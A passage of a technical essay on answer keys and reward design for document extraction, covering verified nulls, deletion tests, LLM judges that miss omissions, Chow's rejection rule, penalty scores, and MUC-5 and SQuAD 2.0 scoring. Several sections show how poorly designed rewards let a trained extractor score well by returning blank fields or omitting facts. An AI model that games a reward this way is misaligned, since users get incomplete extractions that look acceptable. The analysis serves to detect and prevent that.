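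Fox and colleagues therefore built the key from the transcripts. A model wrote a fact sheet for each consultation without seeing any note, and had to support each required fact with a short quotation. Further model calls checked whether the transcript supported the facts, whether they were clinically important, and whether any had come from outside the transcript. Sheets that still had serious problems after one revision were dropped. On 27 of the consultations the team had written themselves, the procedure recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists. This is reassuring, but the figure excludes any facts that both the model and the human author overlooked.

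The team then used the fact sheets to correct the notes, and used a model to map where each note stated each candidate fact. Of 1,791 facts, 574 appeared in more than one place. The mapping was difficult, and a second model had to amend it for 23% of the facts.

Models from two developers checked 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 passed. In 29 of the failures the fact was still in the note, and in 28 the text no longer read naturally. Other attempts removed other information too or deleted text that didn't state the fact, often because the target was a compound such as a patient's "past surgical and medical history". Some failed for more than one reason. In another 151 attempts, the researchers deliberately left one mention in place, and 114 of these passed. Even there, the checking models found more than one remaining mention in 71 notes, so the map had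 missed some.

The deletions cost $7.29 in model calls. Mapping and verification brought the total to about $197 for 185 usable pairs, or roughly a dollar each, not counting the fact sheets and corrected notes. Finding every mention is likely to be the main expense in most deletion projects.

#### Deletion tests on invoices and contracts

Business documents also repeat information. A supplier's name may appear in the letterhead, the bank details and an email address. An invoice total may appear again on a payment slip, and a reader can calculate it from the subtotal and tax. If the schema permits calculation, deleting the printed total does not make the field absent. A PDF's hidden text layer may still contain a number that someone has covered on the page image.

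Removing the governing-law clause from a contract can leave a gap in the numbering, an entry in the table of contents and references to a clause that no longer exists. A model trained on such contracts could learn to return null when it sees signs of editing. One precaution is to make similar edits to unrelated text in other contracts while keeping their governing-law clauses. If the model returns null for governing law in those contracts too, it is responding to the edits.

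Purchase order numbers and discount lines are better fields to delete, because they often appear only once and many real invoices lack them. The printed label should be deleted along with the value, unless the test is meant to include forms with blank boxes. Before using the null, someone should search for the value in its usual formats and read the whole edited document.

Values that appear only once are easier to delete, so a test set made up only of successful deletions will contain too few of the names, dates and amounts that recur throughout a contract. Covering those fields requires exhaustively annotating genuine documents.

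### Letting another model write the key

Some projects avoid human labels by treating another model's output as the answer key. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Scale Script-Based SCRIBES*, trained models to write a script that extracts facts from one webpage and also works on similar pages of the same site. The reward was the F1 between the script's output and reference facts, with partial credit for similar wording. People had labelled fewer than 200 training pages. For other pages, the reference was the facts that a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, extracted directly. On pages with human labels, GPT-OSS-120B found only 42.3% of the facts.

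Suppose a page contains ten facts and the larger model finds four, which become the reference. A script that returns the same four gets an F1 of 1. A script that correctly returns all ten has a precision of 4/10 and a recall of 4/4, so its F1 is 0.57. GRPO would push the policy towards the script that omits six facts.

If the policy tends to overlook the same facts as the labelling model, the problem is also hard to notice. Suppose 1,000 fields contain values, and each model misses 200 of them. If the misses are unrelated, about 40 will coincide. The policy will find the other 160 values that the key lacks, and a reviewer who examines the disagreements can correct the key. If both models miss the same 200 values, perhaps because neither reads footnotes, the policy earns full reward for 200 false nulls, leaving no disagreements to review. Labelling with a model from a different developer may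 reduce the overlap, but it won't help with text that is hard for both models.

Liu and colleagues report what happened to a 14-billion-parameter model under different combinations of human and model-made labels. All figures are percentages.

| Training labels | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-made only | 7.7 | 15.8 | 9.2 |
| Human and model-made, mixed equally | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
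| Human only | 23.0 | 24.3 | 19.9 |
| Human, then model-made for all pages | 22.0 | 30.2 | 22.0 |
| Human, then model-made for pages where scripts found nothing | 25.2 | 23.0 | 21.8 |

Model-made labels helped only when the model had first been trained on human labels. When the second stage used all pages, precision rose and recall fell slightly, as expected if the answer key is missing real facts. But the drop in recall is small for a test set of 65 pages, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed none. Missing labels are also unlikely to explain why the equal mixture did so badly, since half of its examples had human labels.

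Liu and colleagues probably limited the harm with two choices. They discarded pages for which the larger model returned nothing, so the reward never treated a whole page as empty. They also preferred to train on pages where the policy's own scripts had found nothing. An incomplete reference still rewards extraction there, because returning any of its facts scores higher than returning none. With this selection, the larger policy's recall rose from 29.9% to 37.4%. An invoice extractor could use the same approach for values that the labelling model found, but this would not show whether the nulls were right.

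### Separating verified nulls from unverified ones

An answer key can distinguish verified absences from other blanks by marking a null as verified only if someone has read the whole document for that field or a deletion has passed the checks above. The reward can then exclude unverified nulls instead of penalizing any value the model returns for them.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this could help. When they trained on the original DocRED labels but used only a random 10% of the "no relation" examples, recall rose from 32.1% to 52.0%, precision fell from 92.1% to 78.0%, and F1 rose from 47.6% to 62.4%. However, this was supervised training, and they dropped examples at random, not because they were unverified. The loss of precision suggests that ignoring too many nulls is risky, because if no absent fields are scored, the model is never rewarded for leaving a field blank. Each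 field that can be absent therefore needs some verified nulls in training.

A sample can show how reliable the remaining nulls are. If reviewers read the full documents behind 200 randomly chosen nulls and find ten overlooked values, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. If they find none, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. Each important field should have its own sample, since nulls can be reliable for currency but not for purchase order numbers. Reviewers also shouldn't see the extractor's output before they read, since DocRED's annotators rarely added anything to the suggestions they were shown.

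## Checking that a field is truly missing

Verified nulls are expensive if someone has to read the whole document for each one. A search with fixed steps can take over much of the reading, and it leaves a record that another person can check. Suppose an extractor returns null for the purchase order number on a nine-page invoice. The steps for verifying this one absence claim are:

1. Write down what counts as a value and what the document might call it. Here it is the number the buyer gave to the order, which suppliers print as "PO", "order ref." or "your reference". The supplier's own order number doesn't count.
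2. Confirm that the software read every page. Compare the number of pages in the file with the number that produced text, and look at any page with very little text or a poor recognition score.
3. Search each part of the document for candidates, including headers, footnotes, stamps, line items and attachments. Keep anything that might be the value.
4. Compare each candidate with the definition, one at a time, using the text around it.
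5. Record the search terms, the pages covered and the reason for rejecting each candidate.
6. Return "present" if a candidate fits, "absent" if the search covered everything and no candidate fits, and "undecided" in all other cases.

The record for this invoice might look like this:

```json
{
  "field": "purchase_order_number",
  "result": "undecided",
  "pages_in_file": 9,
  "pages_not_read": [7],
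  "searched_for": ["purchase order", "PO", "order no", "order ref", "your ref"],
  "rejected": [
    {"page": 1, "text": "Order no. S-88213", "reason": "supplier's own order number"},
    {"page": 1, "text": "Your ref: J. Patel", "reason": "name of a person"},
    {"page": 9, "text": "PO Box 4410", "reason": "postal address"}
  ]
}
```

Page 7 is a faint scan that the software could not read. All three candidates fail, but the result stays "undecided" until someone looks at that page. If it contains nothing relevant, the result becomes "absent". A reviewer can check the record in a minute or two and may spot a mistake, for example that this supplier prints the buyer's number after "Order no." Only an absent result should count as a verified null in an answer key.

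### Where a search can go wrong

An unread page makes every later step unreliable, and it is easy to detect. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that scores text recognition on each page and sends any page scoring below 85% to a stronger vision model. The paper's case study uses illustrative figures, so the 85% threshold is an untested starting point.

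A model may also never receive the relevant passage, because many systems split a document into passages and give the model only those ranked most similar to the question. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared search methods on 51 questions. With dense retrieval, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning, the evidence never reached the model for 13 questions, compared with 6 for a plain text search. The dense system also declined to answer 11 questions that had answers, while the text-search system declined none. The test is small, but it shows why a null from a system that reads only the top-ranked passages is weak evidence of absence.

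Step 4 considers candidates one at a time because models are often better at judging a single item than at finding every item that qualifies. Chen and colleagues gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.77 when it judged each word separately and 0.48 when it listed all the words that fit. Reasoning before answering nearly removed the difference for stronger models. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's score for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about the same as its score for judging. Separate checks therefore matter most with models that answer without reasoning first.

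Even a complete search may not justify the claim that something is absent, because the place being searched may not exist. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang of the LlamaIndex benchmark) corrects a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. About a fifth of the original questions are meant to be unanswerable, and the revision also accepts "none" as a correct reply if the place named in the question exists and the thing is verifiably not there. For example, "no bicycles" is a correct answer about a street photograph that shows three cars, a box truck and no bicycle. But "none" is not justified when a question asks about pages 200–205 of a document that ends before page 200, because there are no such pages to inspect.

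Contracts raise the same issue. If an agreement says that the fees are in Schedule B but the file has no Schedule B, the result for the fee should be undecided, because the document refers to a fee but doesn't include the schedule that would state it.

Reviewers can also mistake a short set for an empty one. One question in the benchmark asked for "another two companies" with a phone number in a slide deck that had only one more. Two rounds of review accepted an empty set as the answer before an automatic check counted the candidates and found one. Zhang therefore recommends using a program to confirm that a set is empty before accepting it. The audit also found that the documents did answer 14 of the roughly 220 questions labeled "Not answerable". Most of the corrections came from examining questions that one system had answered confidently, so there may be more errors.

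### Why "is anything missing?" is a poor question

It would be simpler to give a language model the document and the finished extraction and ask whether anything is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure this ability, in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed models the original and the shortened version together, and asked for the missing lines.

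The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 of 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on code changes. The inputs averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and an ordinary file-comparison program could do the task almost instantly.

Language models use a mechanism called attention to look up relevant parts of their input. Fu and colleagues suggest that deletions are harder to find than insertions because a deleted line leaves nothing to look up. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, although a placeholder also makes the task easier by showing where to look. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably score higher.

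#### Eight judges on clinical notes

A reviewer of an extraction has no complete copy to compare it with. Fox and colleagues tested that harder situation in their clinical-notes study. Their eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices:

- check only that the transcript supports the note, or also that the note is complete
- answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10
- ask once, or ask eight times and combine the answers

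The judges ranked the flawed note below the correct version in 79–94% of pairs where the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% of pairs where it was an omission. The design that did best on omissions asked the judge eight times to check completeness and give a score.

In practice, the judge has to decide whether to flag a single note without a correct version to compare it with. The table compares some of the eight designs with other methods from the same study.

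| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Completeness yes/no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Production judge told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Pipeline that lists facts and checks each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts and checks each one | 36.9% | 6.2% |

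The yes/no judge detects the most omissions, but it also flags almost a third of the complete notes. The scoring judge flags fewer notes and barely distinguishes incomplete notes from complete ones. Fox and colleagues count a method as usable only if its false-alarm rate is at most 10% and its detection rate is clearly higher. None of the eight designs met both conditions.

Most of the attempted remedies changed how often the judge flagged notes, whether or not the notes had omissions. Telling it to check completeness increased flags on both kinds of notes, and switching from yes/no to a score reduced them. Asking eight times helped only a little. The prompt for the production judge, which Fox and colleagues' company uses in its own evaluations, included an instruction to ignore omissions. Deleting that line did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection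 to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the line deleted, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%.

They also tried an optimiser that rewrites a prompt based on the mistakes it produces. With the optimiser's best prompt for checking individual facts, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose by 5.2 percentage points on the notes used to select the prompt, but fell by 2.3 points on new notes.

These results depend partly on the model and its settings. The judges answered without reasoning first. With a reasoning budget, a simple scoring judge improved from 57.0% to 67.0% on omission pairs held out from the optimiser, but it also improved on additions and alterations, so the gap between omissions and other errors remained. A Gemini model with one of the original prompts flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of complete ones, better than any of the eight designs with the main judge model. It was still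 much worse at detecting omissions than other errors.

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when GPT-5.1 reviewed answer keys, given the rule and all the candidate words. It restored a missing word in 63.6% of the keys that lacked one, but also proposed additions to 54.4% of the keys that were already complete, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For wrong words, the corresponding figures were 94.3% and 64.0%, a clear difference. A reviewer that often suggests additions can therefore appear good at finding omissions when it is mostly guessing.

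#### Listing the facts first

Both methods that worked turn the open question into a series of specific ones. In the pipeline, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second stage removes weak entries and grades the severity of the rest. A judge then decides whether each fact is present in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent and can identify which one.

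The other method does this in one call. The optimiser had written a prompt that tells the model to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, but the model couldn't follow the instruction until Fox and colleagues gave it a reasoning budget. They then flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10. This cost about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline, but the score doesn't show which fact is missing.

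The pipeline still missed 75% of omissions, and the single prompt missed 63%. For critical omissions, they missed 60% and 41%. In 57 of the 293 notes with an omission, the fact still appeared in another part of the note. The pipeline flagged none of these, and the single prompt flagged four. Excluding those 57 notes raises detection to only 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt.

The thresholds also failed on notes from commercial products. False alarms rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the notes counted as clean had passed a less strict check than the test notes.

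Human reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the particular difficulty with omissions may be specific to models.

### What a schema makes easier

An extraction schema already contains the list that the clinical methods had to create. A further experiment by Fox and colleagues suggests that such a list helps much less without a separate verdict on each item. When they gave a simple judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score, the share of omission pairs it ranked correctly rose from 57.0% to 63.4%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list gave 78.6%. Putting the schema in a prompt and asking whether the extraction is complete would therefore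 lose most of the list's benefit. It is better to ask about one field at a time, such as "Does this invoice state a purchase order number?"

The verdicts should also stay separate afterwards, because with about 38 facts per consultation, one missing fact barely changes an average. When Fox and colleagues averaged the verdicts into one score per note, they detected 7.6% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any absent critical fact detected 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

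Extraction is harder than the clinical check in one respect, because the clinical pipeline looks for a specific fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, while a schema specifies only the kind of information to look for.

#### Named clauses in contracts

The closest direct evidence comes from *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026), which tested four models on 510 complete commercial contracts. For each of 41 named clause types, the models had to extract the clause or report it as not present. Expert annotations served as the answer key.

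| Model | Present clauses missed | Absent clauses invented | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 89.0% |

All four models did far better than the judges who had to find an unnamed omission in a clinical note. The tasks differ in other ways, but the result supports asking about named fields. Some of the "invented" clauses may be real clauses that the annotators overlooked, in which case the models did slightly better than the table shows.

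Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model to verify nulls. Llama is the most accurate of the four because most clause types are absent from most contracts, and it seldom reports one that isn't there. But it misses almost a fifth of the clauses that are present. Gemini is the least accurate but misses the fewest clauses. Gemini's errors are preferable for the search in step 3, because step 4 can reject a false candidate but cannot recover a value that the search missed.

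*ContractEval* (2025) also measured how often models wrongly answered "no related clause". The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and over 30% for a small Qwen3 model that did not reason first. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, had a rate of zero. A model that never reports an absence would also score zero, so this rate is not enough on its own to judge a model.

#### Unanswerable questions in long documents

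Models find it harder to recognise that information is absent when documents are long. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database so that their contents were known exactly. Some questions asked about optional fields that particular documents lacked, and others about people or things that appeared nowhere. With 32,000-token inputs, the best of 35 open-weight models invented answers to 1.19% of these questions. At 128,000 tokens the lowest rate was nearly three times as high, and at 200,000 tokens all 11 models tested invented answers more than 10% of the time.

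In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), by contrast, five models invented nothing in 5,760 responses to questions about facts that the text never stated, at any length tested. The results may differ because Roig's documents resemble one another, so a model can copy a missing value from a neighbouring document. If that is right, extractors that process several invoices in one prompt are at greater risk than those that process one at a time.

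Neither result shows how often a model's "not stated" answers are correct, because both rates exclude questions that the documents answer.

Inspecting pages more closely seems to help models recognize when information is missing. *InSight-doc* (2026) describes a system that can zoom in on parts of a page before answering. On the unanswerable questions in two long-document benchmarks, it had F1 scores of 69.1 and 74.4, about 25 points above Qwen3-VL-8B without zooming, though differences in training may explain some of the gain. These scores are still low enough that a null from one reading of a long document needs checking.

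### How much an empty search proves

How strongly an empty search suggests that a field is missing depends on how often the search misses values and how often documents lack the field. Suppose 40% of documents lack a purchase order number, and a search finds 90% of the numbers that are present but returns a false candidate in 5% of the documents without one.

Out of 1,000 documents, 400 lack the number, and the search comes back empty for 380 of them. The other 600 contain the number, but the search misses it in 60. So 380 of the 440 empty results are correct, which means the number is absent about 86% of the time when the search comes back empty.

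If a second search has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it finds no number in 361 of the 380 documents without one and in 6 of the 60 with one. Confidence that the number is truly missing when both searches find nothing rises to 361/367, or 98%.

Now suppose the field is the invoice total, and only 5% of documents lack it. Out of 2,000 documents, 100 have no total, and the search is empty for 95 of them. It also misses 190 of the 1,900 totals that are present. Only 95 of the 285 empty results are correct, so confidence that the total is missing is 33% after one empty search. A second independent search that also found nothing would raise it only to 83%.

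The general formula is:

confidence in absence = a(1 − f) ÷ [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m]

where *a* is the share of documents that lack the field, *f* is the rate of false candidates and *m* is the share of present values that the search misses. Applying it to the error rates from Yadav and Gurugubelli gives the following confidence in a single "not present" answer.

| Model | If 40% of documents lack the clause | If 5% lack it |
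|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 29% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 21% |

These figures assume that each model's average error rates apply to the clause, which may not be true. They still show that when a field is nearly always filled, a null from any of these models is more likely to be false than true. Such nulls deserve the most thorough search, and because they are rare, this adds little work.

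All three inputs should come from the documents at hand, with separate figures for each field. The share of documents that lack the field can come from a sample that people have read in full. The extractor's null rate shouldn't be used for this because it includes values the extractor missed. The miss rate can come from running the search on documents known to contain the value, and the false-candidate rate from running it on documents verified to lack the value.

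A system should not mark a field "absent" if a candidate value might be right, even if another model has voted for null. Yadav and Gurugubelli built a similar rule into a system in which several model-driven agents debate each extraction. The system cannot change "present" to "absent" if a verifier that searches the contract separately has found the clause. It can change "absent" to "present" only if the verifier confirms the clause and the debating agents agree. The system reduced invented clauses by 45% on 120 contracts, but that figure combines the effects of the debate and the rules.

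#### Why two similar searches are not independent

The jump from 86% to 98% assumes that the second search finds 90% of the values the first one missed. This is unlikely if both searches use similar models, because both have trouble with the same values, such as those in a blurred stamp or under an unusual label. If both use the same text recognition output, neither can find a number that the recognition dropped.

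If the second search finds only half of what the first one missed, it comes back empty for 30 of the 60 overlooked numbers in the purchase order example, rather than 6. Confidence is then 361/391, or 92%. For the invoice total, confidence is 49% rather than 83%. If the second search repeats all the errors of the first, running it any number of times adds nothing.

The available evidence suggests that repeated attempts make many of the same errors. When Chen and colleagues pooled repeated samples, a 14-billion-parameter model found 40% of the correct answers in one attempt and 52% in ten. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have found more than 99%.

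Even quite different methods can fail on the same cases. In the clinical study by Fox and colleagues, the pipeline flagged no omission in 53 of 112 consultations, and the single prompt flagged none in 35. Both methods failed in 28 consultations, compared with about 17 expected if their failures were unrelated. Some of the overlap may arise because some consultations had more flawed notes than others, but it is still a reason not to multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both fail.

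Running both searches on 200 documents that contain the value shows how often they miss the same ones. If each search misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they have ten in common, the second search finds only half of what the first missed, and the lower figures above apply.

As with pooled extractors, the second search should work differently from the first. If the first reads extracted text, the second could read the page images. Splitting the document at different points also helps when a value sits on the boundary between two parts. Neither change can recover a value on a page missing from the file, so the page count in step 2 must come from a source other than the extracted text, such as the printed "page 3 of 9" or the sender's list of attachments.

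## Calculating what a reward pays for empty fields

Once an answer key is reliable, someone has to decide how many points each outcome earns. They can check in a few minutes whether a proposed reward favours empty fields by scoring some outputs by hand and comparing the resulting ranking with the one a user would choose.

For the ten-field invoice, extractor C should come last because it returned nothing. Whether A should rank above B depends on how much harm an error does. A's wrong total could lead to a wrong payment, whereas B leaves someone to type in four values.

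| Rule | Extractor A | Extractor B | Extractor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Field accuracy, with credit for true nulls | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Penalty rule, λ = 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty rule, λ = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty rule, λ = 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grounded precision | 0.71 | 1 | undefined |
| Share of fields that pass a string search, if nulls pass | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Field accuracy is the share of fields output correctly, whether as a value or a null. Under the penalty rule, a correct value earns 1 point, a wrong value loses λ points and a null earns 0. Extractor A scores 5 − 2λ, B scores 2 and C scores 0. B scores higher than A when λ exceeds 1.5, and C, which outputs only nulls, scores higher than A when λ exceeds 2.5.

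The string search in the last row gives a blank form the maximum score but deducts 0.1 points from extractor A for its invented due date.

The effect of λ also depends on how the reward identifies errors. If a string search decides which values are wrong, the subtotal entered in the total field passes and A gets 6 − λ. B then scores higher than A only when λ exceeds 4, so a penalty chosen with an answer key will not have the same effect with a string search.

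### When an output contains nothing to check

Suppose the three extractors are three outputs in one GRPO group, and grounded precision is the only reward. The table shows their advantages under three ways of scoring extractor C's undefined precision.

| Score for an empty output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| 0 | +0.34 | +1.02 | −1.36 |
| Skipped | −1 | +1 | none |

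If an empty output scores 1, training makes the blank form more likely and extractor A's output less likely. A score of 0 reverses both effects, but extractor B still scores highest. An extractor that returned only the invoice number would also have perfect precision. Adding another value raises precision, on average, only if its chance of being right exceeds the current precision. After one correct value, precision is already 1, so adding any uncertain value lowers it on average.

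C still does better than A in the table when empty outputs are skipped. An extractor could raise its average over many documents by leaving every difficult one blank. Skipping can do more damage when the reward has several parts. Suppose half the reward is for grounded precision and half for valid JSON. If the code drops precision when it is undefined and rescales the rest, a blank form gets 1.0 and extractor A gets 0.86.

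Giving an all-null output a score of 0 is wrong when the document contains none of the values, for example when someone has filed a delivery note among the invoices. The correct output then scores the same as ten invented values. With an answer key, the code can give an empty output 1 if the key is also empty and 0 otherwise. Without a key, no fixed score is right both for documents that contain some of the values and for documents that contain none.

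### The break-even for one field

Suppose the model has a candidate value for a field, and *q* is its chance of being right. Under the penalty rule, returning the candidate earns 1 point with probability *q* and loses λ points with probability 1 − *q*. The expected score is

*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = *q*(1 + λ) − λ

A null gets a reward of 0, so filling the field gives a higher expected reward when *q* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.9 when λ = 9.

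This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of c, which is less than 1/2, to declining. The system should then decline whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c. The penalty rule corresponds to c = 1/(1 + λ).

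Errors can carry different penalties. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, under which the system declines when its best answer has a higher expected loss than declining. If the two losses are equal, either choice is equally good. A reward could therefore use a larger λ for the invoice total than for the delivery address.

The same threshold applies to a whole output, whose total under the penalty rule is positive only if the share of returned values that are correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ). For extractor A that share is 5/7, which equals the threshold at λ = 2.5, where A and the blank form have the same score. A would score 5 at any λ if it returned null for its two wrong values, but it would have to identify those values as doubtful.

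#### The case for penalizing errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. When a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, a guess can only raise the score, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

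The paper proposes penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This reverses Chow's rule by calculating the penalty from the threshold. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3, which matters to anyone copying the numbers into a reward.

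Stating the threshold lets the same model answer cautiously in one setting and freely in another. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the threshold is hidden, no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right. An extraction prompt could likewise specify how sure the model must be before it fills a field. Kalai and colleagues repeated their case against accuracy-based testing in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

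The argument applies directly to invented values, but applying it to nulls takes more care. One of the paper's examples asks for a person's birthday. Everyone has one, so "I don't know" is never the correct answer, and 0 points is a reasonable score for it. In extraction, null is sometimes the correct answer and sometimes an omission, and the penalty rule gives 0 points for both. With a threshold of 0.75, extractor A would also score below the blank form, even though it returns five of the invoice's six values correctly.

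#### Scoring true and false nulls differently

With an answer key, the reward can give a credit *c* for each true null and charge *m* for each false one. Let π be the probability that the field is present in this document, given what the model has read. A null then earns *c* with probability 1 − π and loses *m* with probability π. It pays to fill the field when

*q*(1 + λ) − λ > *c*(1 − π) − *m*π

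The threshold for *q* is therefore

[λ + *c*(1 − π) − *m*π] ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, *c* = 0.3 and π = 0.6, the threshold is 0.56 if false nulls carry no penalty and 0.26 if they are penalized 1 point. The table gives the threshold for other values of π and *m*.

| Chance that the field is present | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
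| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

A candidate can be right only if the field is present, so *q* is never higher than π. In the bottom row, every threshold is above 0.2, so null is always the better choice. The penalty for false nulls has its largest effect in the top row, where the model is almost sure that the document contains a value.

That effect can go too far. With *m* = 1, a model that is 95% sure the invoice has a due date should return a candidate with a 4% chance of being right. If the two due dates on the training-course invoice are equally likely to be right, *q* is 0.5, and a user may prefer a null so that someone checks the page. When a value is certainly present, the threshold simplifies to (λ − *m*)/(1 + λ). To require a chance of at least *t*, the designer can set

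λ = (*t* + *m*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

With *m* = 0, this is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. Raising *m* to 0.5 increases the λ needed for a threshold of 0.5 from 1 to 2, and the λ needed for a threshold of 0.75 from 3 to 5. Adding a penalty for omissions without raising λ therefore encourages guessing.

On the whole invoice, the extended rule scores A at 5 − 2λ + 3*c*, B at 2 + 4*c* − 4*m*, and C at 4*c* − 6*m*. With *c* = 0.3 and no penalty for false nulls (*m* = 0), B overtakes A at λ = 1.35. This is slightly lower than under the plain penalty rule because B has one more true null than A. With *m* = 1, B overtakes A only at λ = 3.35.

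#### Thresholds hidden in other rules

Field accuracy is the extended rule with λ = 0, *c* = 1 and *m* = 0. Filling a field gives a higher expected reward than leaving it empty when *q* exceeds 1 − π, the chance that the field is absent. If a purchase order number has an estimated 60% chance of being present, the candidate needs more than a 40% chance of being right. For a total that is 95% likely to be present, a 6% chance is enough. For fields that documents nearly always contain, field accuracy therefore encourages guesses that are probably wrong.

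Under F1, the threshold for adding a value depends on the rest of the output. If the number of values in the document is fixed, adding a value with probability *q* of being right increases the denominator by 1 and the numerator by 2*q* on average. F1 then rises when *q* is more than half the current F1. At extractor B's F1 of 0.50, a candidate is worth adding if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The threshold is never above 50%, so F1 is a poor choice where a wrong value does much more harm than a missing one.

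All these thresholds assume that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately and acts on that estimate. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that gradient training can miss the break-even point and drift towards abstaining on everything.

### How earlier tests scored empty answers

Researchers were already arguing about blank fields in the early 1990s. At the Message Understanding Conferences, systems filled templates from text and were scored against answer keys written by human analysts. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor and Sundheim) describes the scoring for the fifth conference, in 1993. A slot was "missing" if the key filled it but the system left it blank, "spurious" if the system filled it but the key left it blank, and "noncommittal" if both left it blank. Other categories covered correct, partly correct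 and incorrect values.

The main score, error per response fill, was the number of incorrect, missing and spurious values divided by that number plus the number of correct values, with each partly correct value counting as half an error. Noncommittal slots did not count. The table applies these categories to the invoice.

| | Extractor A | Extractor B | Extractor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 2 | 0 |
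| Incorrect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Noncommittal | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Error per response fill | 29% | 67% | 100% |
| Error if noncommittal slots counted as correct | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Chinchor and Sundheim acknowledge that leaving out noncommittal slots may seem unreasonable to someone using the system. They left them out because a blank might come from knowledge or from a lack of it. Immature systems often left many slots blank, and they "may benefit unfairly" from credit for the ones that happened to match. This credit would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems on one test set from the previous conference. The rankings would have changed most for immature systems with far more noncommittal slots than anything else.

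This is a good argument for leaving true nulls out of a ranking. If a reward leaves them out, however, a correct blank gets no credit, and the only incentive to leave an absent field empty is the penalty for a spurious value. The scheme's separate rates for missing and spurious values are still useful because they show which kind of error a change in the reward has reduced.

Later question-answering tests gave credit for correct abstentions. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions for which the paragraph contained a plausible but wrong answer. Abstaining on one of these questions scores 1, and any answer scores 0. In the test set, 4,332 of 8,862 questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. The best model at the time scored 66.3,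 and people scored 89.5.

The model's score of 66.3 is only 43% of the way from the score for always abstaining to human performance. The same comparison is useful for any extraction reward that credits true nulls. On a form where 80% of the fields are absent, an all-null output has a field accuracy of 0.8, so an extractor that scores 0.85 is only 0.05 better than leaving every field empty.

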